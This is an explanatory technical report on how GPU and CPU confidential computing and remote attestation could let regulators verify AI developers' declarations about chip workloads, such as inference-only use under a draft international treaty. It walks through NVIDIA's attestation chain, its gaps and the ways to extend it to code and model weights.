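# GPU Confidential Computing and Remote Attestation as a Basis for AI Workload Declarations

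## What a workload declaration is and what attestation could add to it

Confidential computing runs a program inside a protected part of a processor. The machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change this part, which can also prove its state to outsiders. Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who want to rent computers without exposing their data. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large AI models, gained the feature in NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Researchers who work on AI regulation and treaties are mainly interested in the signed statement the hardware produces about its own software. They hope outsiders could use these statements to check what AI developers declare about their chips.

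Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs in a data center and declares that they are used only for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, and not for training, which means producing a new model or changing an old one. A regulator, or perhaps a rival government that has accepted the same limit on its own chips, wants to check the declaration. The operator will not show either of them the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

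*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Its plan for monitoring chips starts with distinguishing inference on existing models from the training of new ones. If each GPU in a cluster of 10,000 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for an NVIDIA H100 in training, the cluster reaches 10^24 operations in about 70 hours. An operator could therefore break the limit in less than a week and run only inference for the rest of the year.

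Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, calls this kind of check inference-only verification. It should establish that the monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. The alternative is to verify training itself, for instance by checking that no run exceeds an agreed size. That would let some training continue, but Lui considers it the harder technical problem.

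### What goes into a declaration

A workload declaration is a chip operator's statement of what code, model and data ran on which chips, for how long and for what purpose. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show what one might look like. Each company would keep a database that accounts for all its computing and lists the GPU-hours, chip type, workload type, model and data for every job. One sample entry assigns 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips to research and development, and names the training script and dataset. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would have companies regularly report how they divide their computing among uses such as AI research, safety research and outside customers, and have third-party auditors verify the figures.

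A declaration covering 30 days for the 10,000 GPUs has to account for 7.2 million GPU-hours. It could be a single line stating that all of them were used for inference with a particular model and version of the serving software, but any part of that line could be false.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the two sides the prover and the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. The prover makes the declaration and tries to show, perhaps falsely, that it complies with the rules, and the verifier checks this. In the example, the operator is the prover and the regulator is the verifier. Under a treaty, the prover could be a government that answers for the companies on its territory.

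A verifier can learn a good deal about a workload without relying on features built into the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU running a small model, and fitted a detector only to recordings of the declared work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. The result is strong, though limited to one chip, and bears directly on whether a verifier can tell inference from training. But a current trace does not identify the model or the program. An operator who declared one model and served another, more dangerous one might well produce the same trace. Baker and colleagues argue that with any method outside the chip, a verifier has to infer what the chip is doing, while features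 built into it could give direct access to its code and data. Attestation is attractive because it could identify the software in a way that a verifier can check.

### The building blocks

The name is a *hash*, a short string that a standard function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, a change to a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with a matching hash. If the operator hands over the hash of its model's weights in January, the verifier can tell in June whether a file is still the same model without having seen the weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all the traffic that enters or leaves a data center, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and the operator cannot substitute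 more innocent data. A hash identifies a file but carries no information about what the file is for.

In attestation, a *measurement* is the hash of a component such as firmware, a disk image or a set of weights. The measurement an approved component should produce is its *reference value*. If the regulator has approved version 4.2 of the operator's serving software, the reference value is the hash of version 4.2.

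A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature with the secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. For example, when a phone installs an update, it checks the maker's signature and rejects the file if someone has altered it on the way.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a machine, isolated in hardware from the rest of it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the example of a phone, which uses a TEE for biometric authentication and to guard cryptographic keys. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that on a server, the TEE encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. This is meant to keep the data safe even if an attacker controls the operating system.

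A program on an ordinary processor, the CPU, loads the model and sends the GPU its work, so the CPU side needs protection too. A *confidential virtual machine* (CVM) provides it by running a complete virtual computer, with its operating system and applications, inside the CPU's TEE. A hospital could run its patient database in a CVM on a rented server, and the cloud company could switch the machine off but not read the records. The CPU and GPU are attested separately. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI services, combines a report signed by the CPU, which contains measurements taken while the CVM started up, with a check that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA part running in its confidential mode.

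Every attestation scheme has to start from something the verifier trusts without a measurement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of remote attestation, gives the example of a computer that starts in stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's word for it. That code is therefore a *root of trust*, the term for the hardware and secret key that every later check assumes to be trustworthy.

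*Remote attestation* is a protocol in which hardware signs its measurements so that a distant verifier can compare them with expected values. In one use that Birkholz and colleagues list, a bank's server refuses to transact with another system until that system has shown it is in a known good state.

### The exchange, step by step

Details differ between manufacturers, and NVIDIA's version has complications of its own, but the generic exchange is short.

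1. The verifier picks a fresh random number *n* (a "nonce") and sends it to the machine.
2. The hardware gathers its measurements *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₖ, one for each component that it covers.
3. It signs the measurements and *n* together, using a secret key that should never leave the chip, and returns the list with the signature. This is the attestation report.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, and checks a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
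5. The verifier confirms that the *n* in the report is the one it sent, and compares each *m*ᵢ with its reference value *r*ᵢ.

Without the random number, the operator can record one good report, change the software and replay the recording every week. Without the certificate, the operator can generate a key on a laptop and sign anything with it. Without reference values, the verifier has an authentic list of strings but can't tell what they represent.

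Birkholz and colleagues point out that the random number shows only when the hardware signed the measurements, which it may have taken long before. If a server started on March 1 and the verifier sends its challenge on March 20, the signature is from March 20, but a startup measurement still describes what the machine loaded on March 1.

The same architecture separates the verifier from the "relying party", which acts on the result. An inspection agency could compare the hashes and tell treaty members only whether each machine passed. This benefits provers because even a list of hashes and firmware versions can help an attacker choose a target.

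### A technology built to keep the owner out

Confidential computing for data centers was developed for cloud customers who do not want to trust the cloud company. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating three roles: a company such as Microsoft runs the chip, a vendor such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, names inference on cloud services as the primary target of NVIDIA's version. Checking a declaration uses the same technology but assigns the roles differently.

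| | Cloud customer | Workload declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the machine | The cloud company | The prover |
| Who chose the code | The customer | The prover |
| Who reads the report | The customer | The verifier |
| What the reader fears | Theft of data, or altered code | A false or incomplete declaration |

Physical access is the most obvious difference. Cloud designs often assume that the company housing the machine will not attack the silicon. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential programs, is unusually explicit about this. It trusts the company as host of the hardware but not as operator of the software that manages the virtual machines, even though the same company is often both. A cloud company could lose customers if it were caught probing a memory bus, but a prover that wants to hide a training run has a motive to try it, and physical attacks on current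 TEEs exist.

The verifier also knows less about the software than a customer does. A customer compares the measurement with the hash of software that the customer wrote or selected, so a match tells the customer most of what they want to know. The verifier gets the hash of software that the prover wrote and may want to keep secret. Baker and colleagues remark that malicious code is less of a worry for the person who writes it, so the verifier has more reason to worry than a customer who wrote the software.

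Nor does the customer care what the cloud company does with its other machines. For the verifier, the other machines are half the problem.

Attestation is sometimes meant to work against a device's owner. Birkholz and colleagues include the case of a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model inside a device and wants to hide it from the customer. They also say that in many cases, such as mobile phones, the owner must not be able to extract the signing keys. Still, they note that possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, and that a verifier may reasonably trust devices on its own premises but not those of others. Baker and colleagues consider a much harsher setting, in which a government may coordinate the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user against the verifier.

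TEE confidentiality is still useful in the new arrangement, because the prover has secrets to protect from the verifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how TEEs on NVIDIA GPUs could run only code that both sides have approved, without giving either side the other's sensitive data. The prover supplies encrypted weights and the verifier supplies encrypted tests. The agreed program runs the tests and releases very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", along with a signature showing that this program produced the result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety evaluations of this general kind in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. So the operator in the example could, in principle, let the regulator test its model without revealing the weights.

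### Four subgoals and five conditions

A true statement about one machine is still a long way from a true statement about 10,000. Baker and colleagues break the distance into four subgoals, for activities that use thousands of AI chips over several months:

- **1.A:** Declared uses are as claimed. The chips that the operator lists as serving the existing model did serve that model.
- **1.B:** Declared uses comply with the rules. The model has passed the required safety tests, say, or its permit covers this kind of service.
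- **2.A:** Known data centers hide no other use. No part of the 7.2 million GPU-hours went into training.
- **2.B:** No data centers are hidden. The operator does not have another 10,000 GPUs in a building that the verifier has never heard of.

If all four subgoals are met, every large-scale use complies, because each use is either declared or undeclared and the subgoals cover both. A prover who wants to cheat will look for the weakest subgoal, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there. Baker and colleagues think that workload certificates, which are signed records from the chips, could in principle serve 1.A, 1.B and 2.A. A certificate ties a result to the code, model and data that produced it. It cannot reveal a building full of chips that never send one, and for 2.B they suggest other means, such as tracking chips from the factory onward or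 building chips that do not work without a license.

The subgoals describe what a whole inspection regime has to deliver. For attestation alone, it is more useful to start from a signed report. Five conditions must hold before the verifier may conclude from that report that the 10,000 GPUs only serve the existing model.

**(A) The report covers the right code and model.** A report that lists only firmware versions leaves the serving program and the weights unnamed.

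**(B) The report is genuine.** It must come from a real chip in the state it describes. An operator who has extracted a signing key can produce correctly signed reports about software that never ran.

**(C) The code does what was declared.** Even if the hash matches the approved serving program, that program may contain a training routine that nobody noticed when they approved it.

**(D) Nothing is missing.** Even if the reports from 9,000 of the GPUs are all in order, the other 1,000 could be used for a training run. This condition, completeness, covers both 2.A and 2.B.

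**(E) Knowing the code tells you the activity.** If the code is a plain serving program and the model is fixed, the verifier knows that the chips answer requests, but not what the requests are for. An AI research agent chooses and writes its own experiments as it runs, so it can pursue very different research under the same hash.

The conclusion requires all five conditions. Conditions A, B and C specify what 1.A requires of a signed report. Condition E has no separate place among the four subgoals because Baker and colleagues consider only rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code, and they leave writing those rules to others. They also count a deployed model's prompts and outputs as data, so they would want to inspect the instructions an agent receives and the experiments it writes. A report that contains only the hashes of a program and its weights does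 not include those instructions or experiments.

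## How an NVIDIA GPU proves its own state

An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode can sign a report that identifies the chip, its firmware, its driver version and its security settings. The report contains no measurement of the application, the programs it launches on the GPU, or the model's weights. The report alone therefore does not meet condition A, which requires it to cover the right code and model. These measurements are missing because of how the GPU starts up and what it measures as it does so.

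NVIDIA publishes only an outline of the design. Much of the public detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Hopper-generation H100 GPU by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. They added logging code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They could not look inside the chip's security processors, which run closed firmware, so parts of their account are inference.

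### From the factory to a protected GPU

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret number called the Device Identity Key into fuses on each GPU, and nobody can change it afterwards. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), software, firmware and the host machine cannot access the key. NVIDIA also issues each GPU a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier cannot inspect the fuses, so the key and NVIDIA's handling of it are the root of trust.

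Three small processors on the chip handle security, apart from the cores that do the AI arithmetic.

| Processor | Work in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU's resources and agrees on encryption keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, produces the attestation report, checks signed commands and wipes memory after use |

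Outsiders do not know for certain which processor produces the report. According to NVIDIA's patents it is SEC2, but a speaker at NVIDIA's 2023 developer conference said it was the FSP. Gu and colleagues consider the difference harmless, since a user has to trust both processors anyway. They also found signs in the driver code that SEC2 handles more of the startup in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, so some details of their H100 description may not apply to later chips.

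When the GPU powers up, *secure boot* ensures that it runs only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. Read-only code in the FSP checks the FSP's own firmware, and on some boards a separate Microchip controller checks it too. The driver, the program on the CPU side that controls the GPU, then copies two pieces of GSP firmware into ordinary memory and gives the FSP the location of the first. The FSP copies this piece, verifies its signature and lets it run. The first piece then loads and verifies the second in the same way. An attacker who controls the host can alter the firmware while it is in ordinary memory, but the altered copy will fail the signature check.

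A valid signature doesn't show that firmware is secure, because NVIDIA also signed its older firmware, including any version in which someone later found a security hole. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for attestation, along with the fact that someone with access to the host can change the GPU's confidential-computing settings. The verifier needs to know which firmware is running and how the GPU is configured. *Measured boot* supplies that information by hashing the firmware for later comparison. The GPU also combines some of these measurements with its fused secret to derive the Attestation Key, which will sign the report, so the key changes if the measured firmware changes.

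The GPU and the CVM now need a private channel, because their traffic crosses the PCIe bus, which the machine's operator can tap. The driver inside the CVM and the firmware on the GPU create a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. Each side sends the other a number computed from a private one. Both can then work out the same secret, but an eavesdropper who has recorded the two messages cannot. They derive separate keys from this secret for different channels and directions. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100: six for the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, the units that move data in and out of the GPU.

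Programs and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU uses them. The chip therefore sets aside most of its memory as the *Compute Protected Region*, which a hardware firewall stops the host from accessing. In their earlier paper, Gu and colleagues give 90% as an example, which would be 72 of an H100's 80 GB. The firewall also hides most of the registers that control the GPU. To test it, Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions on an H100, as an attacker on the host might. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented every register, so the researchers could not tell whether any of those 1,042 is dangerous.

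Only the fence protects this memory. Someone who opened the chip package and probed the connections inside could in principle read it, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such sophisticated physical attacks.

The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so data pass through a *staging buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all read. To load a model, the CVM encrypts the weights with a session key and places them in the buffer. A copy engine fetches them, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into the protected region. Results return by the reverse process. Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so an old message that the host resends will fail to decrypt.

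Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in this scheme. The driver encrypts its commands to the GSP but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data in plain text. A hostile host could follow the progress of these commands and, by changing the markers that track their position, might repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The duration of a transfer also reveals something about its size. These leaks mostly threaten the secrets of whoever is running the workload, but tampering with the order of commands could affect what the GPU does. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

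They could confirm much less about CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. Weights and GPU programs travel along this path, and the software that handles them is closed-source. They saw it fetch the expected encryption keys, but had to infer the rest from what the design would need to be secure.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the regulator wants proof from one of the operator's 10,000 GPUs. Before it looks at any measurements, it has to establish that the signing key belongs to a real NVIDIA chip. The evidence is a chain of five certificates:

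1. The Attestation Certificate contains the public key for checking the report. The GPU signs it with the Device Identity Key.
2. The Device Identity Certificate identifies this particular chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs it.
3. The Provisioner Certificate belongs to that authority.
4. The Model Certificate links the provisioner to the top of the chain.
5. The Root Certificate is NVIDIA's own, and NVIDIA signs it itself.

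The GPU supplies the attestation and identity certificates, and the driver supplies the rest of the certificate chain. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate that makes a false chain appear valid, so the verifier replaces the root with a copy it already has.

Next, the verifier asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. If a GPU's key leaked, for example, NVIDIA could revoke its certificate. A verifier that skipped this check would go on accepting signatures made with the leaked key.

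If the chain passes, the verifier requests the report. It contains the verifier's random number and 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The report also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the basic firmware stored on the card. The verifier checks the report's signature with the public key from the Attestation Certificate.

For 10,000 GPUs, this comes to 640,000 records. NVIDIA publishes the reference values for these measurements in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. The verifier looks up the two version numbers, downloads a manifest for the driver and one for the VBIOS, and checks both signatures, again with its own copy of the root certificate. It then compares the measurements with the values the manifests allow, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

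After the GPU passes attestation, the user can switch it into its *ready state*. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until then. NVIDIA's operations guide states that if someone clears the ready state after attestation, the driver fails to load until the user resets the entire virtual machine. But users can also set the ready state by hand, according to release notes from August 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). This is reasonable for a cloud customer, who would only harm themselves by skipping attestation. In a workload declaration, however, the prover controls the CVM and can set the ready state without attesting anything, so the regulator has to see the signed report.

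It also has to run the check somewhere the operator does not control. In the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier is a program inside the CVM, which suits a customer who chose the software there. Intel (2026) documents a remote alternative called Intel Trust Authority. It accepts evidence from an Intel CPU and up to eight GPUs in one request, checks the CPU's part, forwards the GPUs' part to NVIDIA's attestation service, and returns a single signed result. Intel recommends this combined check over checking the GPU alone because the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE for protection. Proving that these GPUs are attached to that particular virtual machine is a separate problem.

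A verifier can also check the GPU evidence with software on its own premises, but the full check still depends on NVIDIA because, as Intel notes, the software needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data.

### What the report covers and what it leaves out

Intel's documentation includes a sample result for Blackwell GPUs, which is close to what a regulator would receive. Most of its entries record whether a check succeeded: the random number matched, the certificates are valid, and so on. The facts about each GPU fit into a short list, which agrees with the contents that Gu and colleagues describe:

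- Device identity: the hardware model and a unique number for the chip, with certificates to back them.
- Firmware: the VBIOS version, and measurements that match NVIDIA's reference values.
- Driver: the version number, 590.48.01 in the sample, and whether the measurements match NVIDIA's manifest for that version.
- Security settings: in the sample, secure boot is on and debugging is off.

A regulator could use the unique numbers to count the GPUs that respond and to detect whether one GPU responds twice under different names in the operator's inventory. The settings also matter, because NVIDIA's GPUs have a developer mode in which encryption works as usual but performance counters stay accessible. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes.

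Most of the driver runs in the CVM's private memory, which the GPU cannot read, so for the driver entry the GPU presumably measures the firmware that comes with the driver package. Gu and colleagues added their own code to the open-source driver for their experiments, and the GPU still ran in confidential mode. A driver version number in the GPU's report is therefore poor evidence that nobody has modified the driver on the CPU side.

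The list has no entry for the application in the CVM, the programs it launches on the GPU, or the model's weights. It also omits the training data and the number of hours the GPU spent on a job, both of which belong in a workload declaration. Neither NVIDIA nor Gu and colleagues state these omissions explicitly, but they follow from the report's contents.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. The user releases secrets into the CVM, such as the key that decrypts the model, only after the check succeeds. The weights reach the GPU after that, so the startup report cannot contain their hash. When they arrive, the copy engine verifies that they are the same bytes that the CVM sent, but it has no reference value for checking whether they belong to the approved model.

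A new report during the job would not help, because its measurements would still concern firmware and configuration.

Two GPUs in the operator's cluster with the same firmware, driver and settings would both pass attestation even if one served the declared model and the other trained a new model in violation of the rules. Both would produce genuine reports that match NVIDIA's manifests. The regulator could tell the chips apart by their identity numbers, but nothing in the reports would show which one was training. To find out, it would need evidence from the CPU side, where the software that selects the program and loads the weights runs.

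### From one GPU to a rack

Large models do not fit on one GPU. Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, needs about 397 GB for its weights at one byte per parameter, which requires at least five H100s. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between its chips, so the confidential mode must cover several GPUs to protect such a model.

At first it did not. In 2025, Gu and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA had disabled multi-GPU support in the Hopper release current at the time, and some papers on AI governance still describe it as missing. Those descriptions are out of date. NVIDIA now supports it in three generations:

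| Generation | GPUs in one protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One, or all eight in a server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to eight | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 | Encrypted |

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, arrived with version 570 of the driver. It assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one CVM. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs goes through encrypted staging buffers as before, but NVLink traffic is unencrypted, so anyone who can tap those links could read or change the data. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the mode, the company dropped NVLink encryption to improve performance, and attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

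The documents on Blackwell disagree because the software arrived later than the hardware. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still limited each CVM to a single B200. Version 590 of the driver seems to have removed that limit. A user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirms that eight-GPU B200 systems work with this version and full NVLink encryption.

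NVIDIA's current *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, a packaged way to run protected applications, include multi-GPU support for the H100, H200 and B200. Intel's June 2026 documentation covers attesting several H100s or B200s at once. In July 2026, NVIDIA also named the B300, with up to eight GPUs and NVLink encryption.

Each protected group covers one server of eight GPUs, so the operator's 10,000 GPUs would form 1,250 groups, each with its own CVM. The GPU reports don't show which groups are working on the same job. A large training run also has to send data between servers. In the August 2025 release, confidential mode did not work with GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly. The data would instead have to go through the CVM, where software would encrypt it for the network.

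Rubin, the current generation, makes the protected group much larger. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. The operator's cluster would then be 139 racks instead of 1,250 servers. These systems became generally available on Oracle's cloud on October 27, 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reports in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026). For now, the public evidence on Rubin's confidential mode is mainly NVIDIA's own description, and it is far less detailed than Gu and colleagues' account of the H100.

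NVIDIA has also relaxed the requirement for a virtual machine. On October 21, 2026, it introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run sensitive workloads on dedicated servers owned by other companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA says the AI lab operates and verifies the whole environment, while the company that owns the building stays outside the trusted boundary. This makes commercial sense because a lab wants to keep its weights from the company hosting its workloads. But if the lab is the prover in a workload declaration, the arrangement gives the prover control of the entire software stack.

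### What confidential mode costs

Whether a regulator can reasonably ask an operator to keep confidential mode on all year depends partly on how much it slows the chips. The best available figures come from NVIDIA, which served Qwen 3.5 on a B300 system with confidential mode on and off. Across 14 combinations of two input lengths and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. The average loss was 4.9% for the shorter inputs and 2.8% for the longer ones. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations reached that level.

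If the same range applied to the operator's cluster, confidential mode would reduce output as much as switching off 100 to 750 of its 10,000 GPUs. That loss is noticeable but probably tolerable for a company that wants to show compliance. Attestation contributes almost nothing to it, because it happens at startup and adds no delay to individual requests. Most of the loss comes from encrypting and securely launching each piece of work on the GPU, so a workload made of many small pieces loses more than one made of a few large ones. Workloads that move a lot of data between CPU and GPU can also slow down, since encrypted transfers have less bandwidth.

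Other setups may slow down much more. gentic.news, a weaker source, reports a 61% slowdown for the same Qwen model on Blackwell when confidential mode disables NVLink multicast, which lets one GPU send the same data to several others simultaneously. NVIDIA ran its baseline without the serving software's symmetric memory option, so its comparison may leave out the fastest unprotected configuration. Its figures also do not cover training, in which GPUs exchange large amounts of data within and between servers, so an operator that has to attest its training runs cannot assume a slowdown of a few percent.

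### Other AI chips

Developers increasingly mix NVIDIA GPUs with other chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a post by elsiejang1, notes that Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia as well as NVIDIA GPUs. OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom to supplement its NVIDIA fleet. According to the same post, Google's TPUs do not yet support chip-level confidential computing.

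Other accelerators could use the same method. Gu and colleagues point to research designs for several, including Graphcore's IPUs, and describe industry standards that would let any PCIe device identify itself and report its firmware to a CVM. But NVIDIA's is the only commercial system for data-center AI chips whose attestation outsiders have documented in this much detail. If an operator also uses TPUs, a rule based on GPU reports would not cover them, and they would have to be verified by other methods.

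## How a report can be extended to the code and the model

The CPU's attestation report can cover what the GPU's report omits, because it has room for hashes of the program in the CVM and of the files that program uses. Intel's CVM technology is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD and Arm have equivalents.

### From the launch image to the weights

When the host creates a CVM, an Intel component called the TDX module hashes the machine's initial contents and stores the result in a register named MRTD. These contents are typically the virtual firmware, the first code the CVM runs, according to *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), in which the security company CENSUS tested TDX and H100 GPUs on Google Cloud.

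The firmware starts an operating system, which starts the serving program. Four run-time measurement registers record these later components. Software can add to a register but cannot overwrite it. To record a component whose hash is *m*, the TDX module replaces the register's old value *R* with

*R*′ = *H*(*R* ‖ *m*),

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Suppose the firmware records the kernel before starting it, the kernel records the disk image, and a startup script records the serving program. A malicious program cannot remove its own entry. It can add more entries, but it cannot feasibly find one that would return the register to its approved value. The CVM also keeps a log of the entries, so the verifier can recompute the chain and see which component differs.

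The weights can be added last, through REPORTDATA, a 64-byte field in a TDX report that a program inside the CVM can fill with anything. The program can hash the weights as it loads them and put the hash there. The field holds only two SHA-256 hashes, so a program with more to report can write a list and put the list's hash in the field. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) does this on an older Intel TEE with a short document that describes the model.

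The CPU signs this field without checking it, so a malicious program could load one model and enter the hash of another. The verifier can rely on the field only if it trusts the program that filled it, so it has to check the launch image and the run-time registers first.

The CVM cannot sign the final report itself. The CPU attaches a checksum to the report that only the same machine can verify. Intel's quoting enclave, a small program in its own protected area, verifies the checksum and signs a version of the report that outsiders can verify, which Intel calls a quote.

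CPU evidence also has to cover the GPU driver, because the GPU's report does not. CENSUS warns that a compromised driver could tamper with the encrypted session between CPU and GPU. One remedy is dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every block it reads from a disk against a known hash. If the driver is stored on a disk checked this way and a run-time register records the disk's hash, modifying the driver will change the register's value.

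### Turning a hash into known code

A matching register value is useful only if the verifier knows which code produces it. If the source code is public, the verifier can compile it and compare hashes. This requires a *reproducible build*, in which everyone who follows the instructions gets exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often differ because compilers insert dates or use different versions of a library.

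CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from published source with fixed tool versions, and the hash matched Intel's signed copy. It also found that one of the build scripts reuses an old build environment if one exists, which can make the hashes differ. Intel offered no comparable procedure for the TDX module when CENSUS did its tests in April 2025. Google supplied a signed copy of its virtual firmware but no source code. A verifier could confirm that both components were the expected ones, but it had to trust the companies about what the code does.

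If an operator also wants to keep its serving software secret, an auditor can read the source code privately, build it and publish the hash of the approved build. Duddu and colleagues call this auditor an endorser and have it specify which claims each program may produce. For instance, if the endorser has approved a program only for measuring accuracy, the verifier should reject that program's claims about training data. Their prototype stores these approvals in the verifier's own software.

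This also requires trust in the auditor, whose approval can be wrong if they miss something in the code. Every update has a new hash and needs a new approval, so an operator that changes its serving software every week would need 52 approvals a year.

### CPU and GPU together on Google Cloud

At the time of CENSUS's tests, Intel's combined check of CPU and GPU did not work on Google Cloud, so the team linked the two attestations by hand:

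1. The client sends a random number to a server program in the CVM.
2. The server creates a new key and a certificate for it, and requests a CPU quote. The quote's REPORTDATA covers the random number and the certificate's hash.
3. The client checks the quote and opens an encrypted connection with that certificate, so it knows that the attested CVM is at the other end.
4. The server checks that its GPU is in confidential mode and ready, and obtains a signed token from NVIDIA's attestation service.
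5. The client checks the token and uploads its workload.

The server, not the client, picks the random number for the GPU check. The client therefore relies on the measured server program to attest the GPU correctly, so the GPU's evidence also depends on the CPU measurements. The workload arrives after all the measurements are taken, so they don't cover it. That is fine for a cloud customer, who knows what they uploaded. In a workload declaration, the operator uploads the workload, so the server program would have to hash it and report the hash.

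The basic procedure worked. CENSUS reproduced MRTD with a Google tool and predicted one of the run-time registers exactly, though it did not try to predict another that varies more between startups. Some of its other findings would cause problems for a regulator. Intel can derive the private key that certifies each machine's signing key, so it could in principle re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain. That matters more in a treaty between rival governments than in a cloud contract. CENSUS also found a non-malicious bug in Intel's attestation service and advises clients to compare the service's answer with the original quote. A newer NVIDIA driver than the deployment guide specified crashed the virtual machine, so an operator may have little freedom to choose among approved versions.

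### PAL\*M: certificates for work on large models

*Property attestation* uses this machinery to show that a stated property holds, such as "this model was trained on this dataset", without revealing the model or the data. Duddu and colleagues built the first hardware-based framework for it, Laminator. For example, one protected program trains a model and then signs a statement containing hashes of the dataset, the training settings and the trained model. All the work had to fit inside the CPU's protected area, and their largest model had only 14.7 million parameters.

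PAL\*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Laminator, adapts the idea to large language models. It divides the work among four roles. An *initiator* asks the prover to perform an operation, and the verifier checks the resulting certificate against reference values from a *trusted authority*. The initiator could be one of the operator's own engineers. Intel and NVIDIA would provide the reference values for the hardware, and an auditor would provide those for models and datasets.

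The initiator sends the prover the operation's name, a challenge, and either the inputs or instructions on which of the prover's own files to use. PAL\*M's program in the CVM hashes the inputs as they enter protected memory, runs the operation on the CPU and GPU, and hashes the outputs. It binds these hashes, the operation's name and the challenge into REPORTDATA and obtains a quote. When the operation uses the GPU, the evidence also includes the GPU's attestation token.

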